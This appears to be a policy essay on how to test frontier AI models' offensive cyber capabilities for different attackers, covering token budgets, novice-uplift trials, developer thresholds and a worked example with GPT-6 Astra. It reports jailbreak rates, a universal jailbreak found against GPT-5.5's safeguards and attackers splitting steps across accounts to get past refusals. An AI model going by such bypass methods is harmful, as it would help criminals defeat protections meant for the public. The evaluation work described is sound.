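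The formulas can also mislead when *p* is an average over different tasks. If a model always solves one task and never solves another, its average success rate is 50 percent, and the formula gives it a 99.9 percent chance of success after ten tries, even on the task it never solves. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59 percent of its runs on ten long attack scenarios but failed every run on one of them. An attacker facing that scenario could not rely on the 59 percent average.

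### Longer runs

An attacker can pay for longer runs instead of more runs. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported an experiment with Irregular, in which both organisations gave models much larger budgets than testers normally allow. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Older models had tended to get lost or stuck, so a larger budget mostly just increased the cost. Models released from November 2025 onwards could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

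Success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points. At that rate, another 5.4 points would require 100 million tokens, and 5.4 more would require 200 million.

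Even long runs were cheap. AISI paid about $10 on average, and always less than $60, for a run with a 50-million-token limit. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 to nearly $100. A tester's larger expense is repeating such runs across many tasks.

An attacker may use fewer tokens per success with a smaller budget for each attempt. In AISI's example, the small budget uses 40 million tokens per success, while the large one uses up to 167 million. Someone who can attack any of a thousand companies might do better with many short attempts, which succeed against the easy targets. On subsets of difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that the number of tokens used per success first fell as the budget grew, because short runs rarely worked, and then rose as the extra tokens went into runs that had already gone wrong.

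Some tasks need a long run. About 8 percent of AISI's short tasks were solved only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. A later AISI report, *More compute, more capability*, found that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Across cyber and programming tasks, the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a one-week task takes billions.

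A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 80 percent success. For the best models at the time, it was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The limit also affects how fast models appear to improve. Over the previous year, the trend in AISI's time horizons was about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit.

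The UK AI Security Institute still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for some tests, together with simple agent software. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. A low limit makes sense for comparing models over several years, but the institute acknowledges that it understates what they can do. It also doesn't represent a poor attacker, since an amateur can easily pay for more tokens. The limit made little difference to how open-weight models compared with closed ones. When the institute raised it to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models.

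In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where extra tokens stop helping. All ten models they examined on AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it lacked the ability to go further, and Mythos Preview probably because it was already completing most of the steps.

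McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, splitting 10 million tokens into ten runs raised the average success rate from 65.7 to 72.0 percent. The benefit was smaller for newer models, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with a single long run. They didn't make this comparison for the hacking tests. If the same pattern holds there, tests that use many short attempts will increasingly understate what the newest models can do for an attacker.

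### The Princeton experiment

Wei and colleagues studied how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent on a tiny budget, without expert advice or a stronger model to learn from. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, on 36 hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The agent solved 58 percent of the puzzles on average, with one attempt of up to 20 rounds at each.

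They tried five kinds of improvement:

- repeating the attempt up to ten times;
- allowing more rounds within each attempt;
- having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure;
- fine-tuning the model on 33 of its own successful solutions to practice puzzles;
- having the model redesign the steps that its agent software follows.

The budget was 8 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which cost less than $36. Rewriting the instructions worked best, raising the success rate by more than 40 percent relative to the starting point, to at least 81 percent of the puzzles. Plain repetition and extra rounds also helped, but with diminishing returns, partly because the agent often got stuck repeating the same command.

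To estimate the effect of repetition, the researchers ran the agent 12 times on each puzzle. If *c* of the 12 runs succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *k* runs includes at least one success is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(12 − *c*, *k*) / C(12, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For a puzzle that the agent solved in 3 of 12 runs, five tries give an 84 percent chance. Putting *p* = 0.25 into the simpler formula gives only 76 percent. When *p* comes from a small number of runs, the simpler formula is too low on average.

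The gain of more than 40 percent compares a single attempt with methods that allow several, which makes it less surprising. If all the puzzles were equally hard, a second attempt alone would have raised the success rate from 58 to 82 percent. The puzzles were also easy by 2026 standards, and the model was small and had plenty of room to improve, so the figure shouldn't be applied to a frontier model or a company network.

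The experiment is better evidence about what an attacker can afford. The amateur attacker RAND describes could pay for it 27 times over, and the researchers published their code. The same approach would help less against a target that keeps a record of failed attempts. The attacker would then have to improve the agent beforehand, through fine-tuning or better software, which quickly uses up a small budget.

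### Novices with and without AI

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI models help people carry out cyberattacks, which none of the experiments above measured. AISI commissioned the trial from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants with less than expert hacking skill attempted three simulated multi-stage attacks, half of them with access to AI models and half without. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

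Hardly anyone completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for participants with a technical background. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Few of these differences were statistically significant. If novices made up about half of the participants, there were around 40 novices with AI and 40 without, and an 18-point gap between groups that small could easily be chance.

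AI helped novices most with the first questions of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills, or enough encouragement to carry on, rather than making them better at every step.

The models' safeguards also led to at least one refusal for half of the participants with AI. Of those participants, 40 percent, or about one in five of all AI users, had to follow up three or more times. The trial measured the help a beginner got from safeguarded chatbots, which is close to what many amateur criminals had in 2025.

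That result quickly went out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the earlier trial had eight hours. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only to deal with stuck processes.

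Both the models and the way of using them had changed. A chatbot tells a novice what to type, while Claude Code runs the commands itself. The follow-up doesn't show which change mattered more. It also included no novices, so the claim that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same is an inference, though a reasonable one given how little the researchers contributed.

In one case, a model used progress that a different model had left behind on the target. An attacker's first attempt against a real company may therefore help later attempts succeed if the company doesn't clean up properly after it.

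Expert help may improve results more with agents than with chatbots. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in a three-day hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box, AI agents made experienced teams much more productive, while less skilled teams got weaker results. This seems to conflict with the larger gains for novices in RAND's trial, but neither finding is very strong. Only 120 of the 1,078 teams in the competition used AI agents, and they probably chose to, so they may have differed from the other teams in other ways.

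### Maximum effort or matched effort

Some evaluators want to push a model as far as they can, because an attacker can keep improving an agent for years after the model's release. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, then showing that it has stopped. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that more computing no longer lets the model complete harder tasks.

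The opposing view is that a test should represent a stated attacker. Few criminals can run a model at length with expert tools and no safeguards, so a score obtained that way may lead a company to restrict a model that would hardly help them. RAND's novices mostly failed even with strong chatbots. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues chose a low-skilled attacker and built a set of eight tasks that such a person might realistically try. The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises companies to state the skills, tools and resources they assume an attacker has.

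Much of the disagreement comes from using thresholds that measure different abilities. Amazon's safety threshold concerns what a moderately skilled person could do with a model's help, so testing it requires people of about that skill. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold concerns what a model can do without human intervention, so it calls for the strongest autonomous test available. A low score in a test with moderately skilled people wouldn't show that a model is below OpenAI's threshold.

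Limiting the token budget to what an amateur could afford makes little difference. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, cost $168, so $1,000 would pay for five runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the quickest run at an estimated $50. An amateur would be held back more by the safeguards and by having to break into the network, but AISI had switched off the safeguards and started the model inside. A tester who wants to represent an amateur should therefore change the safeguards, the starting position and the human help, and leave the token budget high.

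Even a "maximum" test may involve too little effort to represent a state attacker. RAND's OC4 operation has a $10 million budget, enough for nearly 60,000 runs at $168 each, and specialists who can build tools and choose where the model should look. No published test comes close to that level of effort. The extra runs might add little on a network that the model already compromises every time, but they could help find a rare flaw in well-protected software.

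The strongest argument for testing at maximum effort is how quickly RAND's result became outdated. The trial ended in January 2026, and by April an ordinary commercial product could do what its participants could not. A test matched to today's amateurs is a poor guide to what next year's amateurs could do, because they will have better free tools and cheaper tokens. The high-effort result should count for more when a decision can't be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights. A matched test is more useful for a hosted model, because the developer can tighten its safeguards if attackers improve.

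Testers can often use the same runs to assess attackers with large and small budgets. If they let each run use up to 100 million tokens and record when it succeeds, they can calculate the score for every smaller budget too. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores for the full range of budgets, since the high end is informative about well-funded attackers and the low end about those with less money. Human help is harder to cover this way because each skill level needs its own participants, and RAND's trial took about five months.

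## Which model condition to test for each kind of attacker

A cyber assessment has to determine which version of a model each kind of attacker could use, with which safeguards and how much effort. Developers' safety frameworks offer limited help because most of their cyber thresholds describe what a model can do but not who is using it.

### The attackers in developers' frameworks

Developers use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum collected the cyber thresholds of six companies as they stood in January 2026.

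| Company and level | What a model must do to reach it | Attacker named |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help someone find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them | A moderately skilled person, such as one with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking |
| Anthropic | Significantly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | None |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
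| Meta | Take over a well-protected company network by itself, exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch them, or cause widespread economic damage through fraud | None |
| Microsoft, High | Help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | A person of low to medium skill |
| Microsoft, Critical | Help find and exploit major flaws, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | A low-skilled person for the flaws, a well-resourced expert for the hardened targets |
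| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks that stop attackers from scaling up | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | Exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out new attack strategies on hardened targets from a high-level goal | None |

Only Amazon and Microsoft say how skilled the attacker is, and only Microsoft mentions a well-resourced expert. The Forum interprets most frameworks as focusing on models making attacks easier for low-skilled people, and says they rarely discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups. It also notes that the companies have not defined words such as "significant" or settled whether a little help to thousands of novices counts for as much as a lot of help to one group.

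A threshold based on novices could miss a model that saves a state's hackers six months of work. OpenAI's and Meta's thresholds for autonomous attacks would probably catch such a model, but they wouldn't show which attackers could use it.

Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. The 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but no longer includes the cyber threshold from January. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it publishes to comply with a Californian law.

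The July policy is more specific about attackers in areas other than cyber. For known biological weapons, it recommends that a developer show that individuals and fairly small teams have not become significantly more dangerous. For automated research, the same argument has to cover teams backed by top-tier states. In both cases the developer must consider theft of the weights as well as use of the product. A cyber threshold that specified attackers this way would give testers much more information than the one it replaced.

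OpenAI now has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development too for one rated Critical. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, divides cyber risk into three tiers. The middle tier closely follows the High threshold but adds that the model's help goes to "small organizations". In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would also revise the *Preparedness Framework*, but did not say whether the new version would name attackers.

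### What governments ask for

Britain's AISI tests a model's hacking ability and its safeguards separately. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports both results for GPT-5.5. The model failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower, as had every model before it. In the safeguard test, experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks for agents.

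The ability test better represents a state that holds the weights, and the safeguard test better represents a skilled customer. Readers can easily confuse the two, so AISI points out that its Zero Energy results for the Astra models do not reflect public versions with safeguards on. Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to those results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. That advice is sensible if downloadable models will catch up within months, but it isn't evidence that an ordinary Astra customer can break into a hardened network today.

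An executive order of 2 June 2026 told US agencies to set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. It also called for a classified benchmark of cyber ability to decide which models the review should cover. Outsiders can't tell which model condition the benchmark uses because it is classified. CAISI's public assessments are more informative, and include closed models with their filters off and open-weight models with their original refusals.

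Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as one that goes beyond best practice. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template framework for these companies. An earlier version of the template, also from METR (2025), treats cyber offence as one of four main risks. A company using it would define risk tiers by what a model can do, describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when its models might reach the higher tiers.

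Under the code, testers should also draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers realistically could. This is the closest any official text comes to calling for different tests for different attackers. But the developer chooses which attackers are relevant, and the only attackers OpenAI names in its cyber tiers are "small organizations."

### A table of test conditions

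The table below is an original synthesis of the evidence on access, cost and testing, not an official standard. The attacker levels are RAND's.

| Attacker | Model version | Safeguards | Effort | Human skill | Comparison baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone criminal with a commercial account (OC1–OC2) | The closed model as customers get it | All on, including bans | Several days, several accounts, known jailbreaks, up to $1,000 | Beginners and one working professional | The best open-weight model |
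| Lone criminal with a downloadable model (OC1–OC2) | The best open-weight model, at a cheap host | The host's checks, plus any refusals left in the weights | Up to $1,000 of tokens, free agent software | The same people | The previous best open-weight model and web search |
| Large criminal group (OC3) | The best open-weight model, tuned on the group's own tools | None | Several months, up to $1 million, many targets | About ten experienced operators | The same operators with their usual tools and the untuned model |
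| State with frontier weights (OC4–OC5) | A late helpful-only copy of the frontier model | None | More runs, tools and training until scores stop rising | Specialists who direct the model | The same specialists without it |

Lone criminals need two rows because they can choose between a strong model with safeguards and a weaker one without. In the first row, the tester uses the ordinary product, which is all the developer will sell to such a person. Bans have to stay on because letting a caught user continue would exaggerate the risk. For Claude Fable 5, this row would mostly measure the older Opus 4.8, because Anthropic found the two performed similarly on cyber tasks once Fable's classifiers were on.

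A budget of several days and $1,000 matches RAND's amateur attacker. A test in which nobody tries to get past the safeguards represents only the most naive criminal, while a thousand hours of expert jailbreaking would represent a better-resourced attacker. Testers should also be allowed to split the work across sessions and accounts, since OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps this way. The test includes a working professional because a beginner may not notice that a partly refused answer is still useful. The baseline is an open-weight model because a criminal who lost their account would switch to one.

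In the second row, a lone criminal can afford a large model by using a host that charges by the token. If a copy without refusals is available at that price, the tester should use it. The row omits fine-tuning because free copies without refusals make it unnecessary and most amateurs couldn't do it well. Both rows use the same people, so any difference in results comes from the models. The baseline is the previous best downloadable model because the test is meant to find what the newest one has changed.

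A large criminal group can afford a private server and engineers to tune a model, but it can't train a frontier model and would struggle to steal one. The test should therefore use a tuned open-weight model with no outside safeguards. The budget and staffing assumed for the group are RAND's figures for a syndicate. The test should cover many targets because ransomware crews can abandon a difficult victim, and it can start inside the network because they can buy access. Giving the same operators the untuned model shows whether the tuning was worth its cost. For a new closed model, the tester should also test the version offered to vetted customers, in case the group gets an account through a front company.

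For a state, a late helpful-only copy of the model with its filters off is the best public substitute for stolen weights. Testers should keep increasing their effort until the scores level off, since no test they can afford will come near a state's limit. They also lack a state's secret exploits, but inside a sealed network they could use flaws that the developer has found and not yet disclosed. Specialists need to be able to direct the model, as a state's hackers would. The baseline should be the same specialists working without the model, because a state already employs such people.

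This last row applies only to states that could plausibly have frontier weights. For China's top services, the tester may have to substitute the best Chinese model. For Iran or North Korea, the tester may have to use the large criminal group's row and allow more people and time.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compared real AI-assisted attacks with a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. They question whether an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques still shows how much risk that attacker poses. This is a good reason to keep skill and model version in separate columns. A beginner who obtained unrestricted frontier weights would be grouped with state actors by model version but with lone criminals by skill.

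### A worked example with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, with a Critical cyber rating, about a week after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. An assessor that day could have used GLM-5.3 as the baseline for criminals.

Let *C* be an attacker's success rate with the new closed model, using whatever access that attacker has, and *O* their success rate with the best open-weight model. The uplift from the new release is *C* − *O*. If *C* is lower than *O*, the uplift is zero, because the attacker can use the open-weight model instead.

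Astra scored 42.4 percent on the exploit benchmark ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. CAISI measured GLM-5.3 at 9.4 percent. If a lone criminal gets past Astra's safeguards with probability *b*, then *C* is 42.4 × *b* percent. Astra is a better choice than GLM-5.3 only if *b* exceeds 9.4 / 42.4, or about 22 percent.

Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test, so 8.5 percent got through. With one attempt per task, *C* would be 3.6 percent, well below GLM-5.3's score. If the criminal could make three independent attempts per task, *b* would rise from 8.5 to 23 percent and *C* to 9.9 percent, slightly above GLM-5.3's score. Astra's refusals alone would therefore not deter a persistent criminal.

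But the real value of *b* should be lower, because OpenAI ran that test without the classifiers that protect the public product and used jailbreaks written by attacker models, which many criminals couldn't match. At launch, the public product blocked exploit creation but allowed defensive work such as secure code review. However, the ExploitGym scores come from different testers, and the formula assumes that a criminal uses one model at a time. Someone might use Astra to find a flaw during an apparently innocent code review, then use GLM-5.3 to write the exploit, so participants in a live-product test should be free to use both.

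A large criminal group would see a bigger difference between Astra and GLM-5.3 on long attacks. Astra completed 9 of 10 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, while GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13. The two sets of scenarios differ, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Tuning might help GLM-5.3 use the group's tools but would be less likely to give it Astra's persistence. The group would have difficulty getting Astra without its filters. Before the launch, OpenAI planned to give advanced cyber access first to a set of testers and later to approved defenders on Daybreak Blue. Astra would therefore add little for the group on the first day, and perhaps a lot once a front company gained access to Daybreak Blue.

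A state with the weights could use Astra's full capabilities. The strongest evidence of these is a browser attack that Astra built in a total of 41 hours, with nobody suggesting where to look. In a different test, on flaws disclosed after its training data ended, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks. Irregular found that Astra succeeded on 63 percent of FrontierCyber's Easy challenges, 30 percent of the Medium ones and 39 percent of the Hard ones, while Sol succeeded on 14 to 17 percent at each level. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, so a state would still need its own specialists for the best-protected targets.

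| Attacker | What Astra adds over the next best means | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lone criminal | Little, if the filters hold | A test of the complete product with beginners |
| Large criminal group | Little at launch, possibly a lot through a vetted account | A test of the Blue version with skilled operators |
| State with the weights | Probably a large gain in speed and number of targets | A trial of specialists with and without Astra |

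OpenAI's Critical rating is consistent with all three rows. The rating describes what Astra can do without human help, and the three verdicts differ because attackers have different access to Astra and different alternatives.

### When criminals already have the same help

For some jobs, the best open-weight model is already good enough. GLM-5.3 can turn newly published Firefox fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each, so a closed model that does the same work at the same price gives almost no extra help to a criminal who can run GLM-5.3.

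Anthropic uses similar reasoning in a draft system for rating jailbreaks. SecurityBrief UK illustrates it with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before its disclosure would have been extremely valuable to attackers. Finding it today would have no value to them, because ordinary scanners and existing models can already do that. Anthropic aims to let developers and governments describe the severity of a jailbreak in the same terms.

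But help is only "the same" if its cost and reliability are also similar. Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per solved task was about a third of Sol's. A model that does the same job for a third of the price lets a criminal with a fixed budget attempt three times as many attacks. Anthropic's draft also counts a jailbreak as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or money that an attack requires.

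GLM-5.3 could build complete browser exploits, which Kimi K3, the best downloadable model before it, had never managed in testing. By this method, GLM-5.3's release probably added more to what criminals could do than Astra's did, although Astra is much more capable. The comparison also creates a bad incentive, because each developer can use the last release to excuse its own. Publishing the overall level of threat alongside the uplift would make that excuse less convincing.

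### Why not run one worst-case test?

The best place to begin is a single test with no safeguards, expert help and a huge budget, which is simpler than a separate test for each kind of attacker. If the model fails even under these conditions, every weaker attacker should fail with it, and the assessor can stop. OpenAI used this reasoning before it released gpt-oss.

It works less well when the model passes. Astra's result on Zero Energy doesn't show whether a criminal with an ordinary account could do something similar. OpenAI acknowledges a related limit in its own screening tests. These can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but they can't prove that it has. An assessor who relied only on Astra's result might restrict the model for everyone, including defenders, to withhold help that criminals can download.

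A worst-case test can also miss a real danger because it switches the safeguards off. For example, it could not have found the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. It isn't always the safer test to run either, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

Running the tests in the other rows needn't add much to the computing bill. Twelve runs of Zero Energy at Astra's median price cost about $5,100. Recruiting people at several levels of skill is far more expensive. It would be reasonable to run the state test first and pay for the others only if the model does well. OpenAI already publishes something like this for biology, where the nonprofit SecureBio tested helpful-only copies of Astra and two versions with safeguards.

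### When access changes after the test

Access can change while a long test is running. RAND's trial with novices took about five months, and access to Mythos expanded from selected partners to open applications in about six months. Safeguards also change between versions. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1 to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5, but to allow some searching for vulnerabilities in source code. Policies change nearly as quickly. Anthropic's policy page lists versions from 3.0 in February to 3.3 in May, and version 3.4 followed in July.

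Most changes in access affect who can use a model, not what the model can do in a given condition. If OpenAI moves Astra onto Daybreak Blue, test results for the Blue version stay valid, and the assessor only has to apply them to more people. So it helps to store results by condition and keep a separate list of who has access to each. The assessor should check that list again after a new open-weight release, a widely shared jailbreak or a change to an access programme.

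Each verdict also needs an expiry date. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, the criminal rows for Astra should expire at the short end of that range, in early January 2027, even if nothing else happens. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a trial of human skill may be out of date by the time it ends, as RAND's was, and cheaper automated tests can only partly replace it.

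### If somebody steals the model

Theft by a state does not necessarily affect criminals. An intelligence service that steals Astra's weights has good reason to keep them secret, to protect its source and to stop rivals from using them. If it does, the theft affects only the state's row, which already assumes a model without safeguards.

A public leak would affect every row. Criminals could run Astra without filters, and *O* on ExploitGym would rise from 9.4 percent to about 42.4 percent. They would still have to pay for hardware, at least until an underground host offered Astra by the token. If Astra needs as much memory as Kimi K3, renting a server would cost about $2,000 a day, which a large group could afford immediately.

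The assessor should report a leak of the weights as a separate case, not average it into the criminal rows. With an assumed 5 percent chance of a leak, averaging raises the expected score only from 9.4 to about 11 percent, which is not what criminals would score either with or without a leak. The assessor can prepare for this case with little extra work by running the state's test again without the specialists. The results would give a first estimate of what criminals could do as soon as the weights leaked.

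Because the weights might leak, a cyber assessment should also cover their security. Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft for models that could help small teams make known biological weapons. Once models can automate the work of top research teams, it recommends security roughly at the level RAND designed to stop standard state operations. Astra's low rating for lone criminals depends on similar protection, because it assumes that they can reach the model only through OpenAI.
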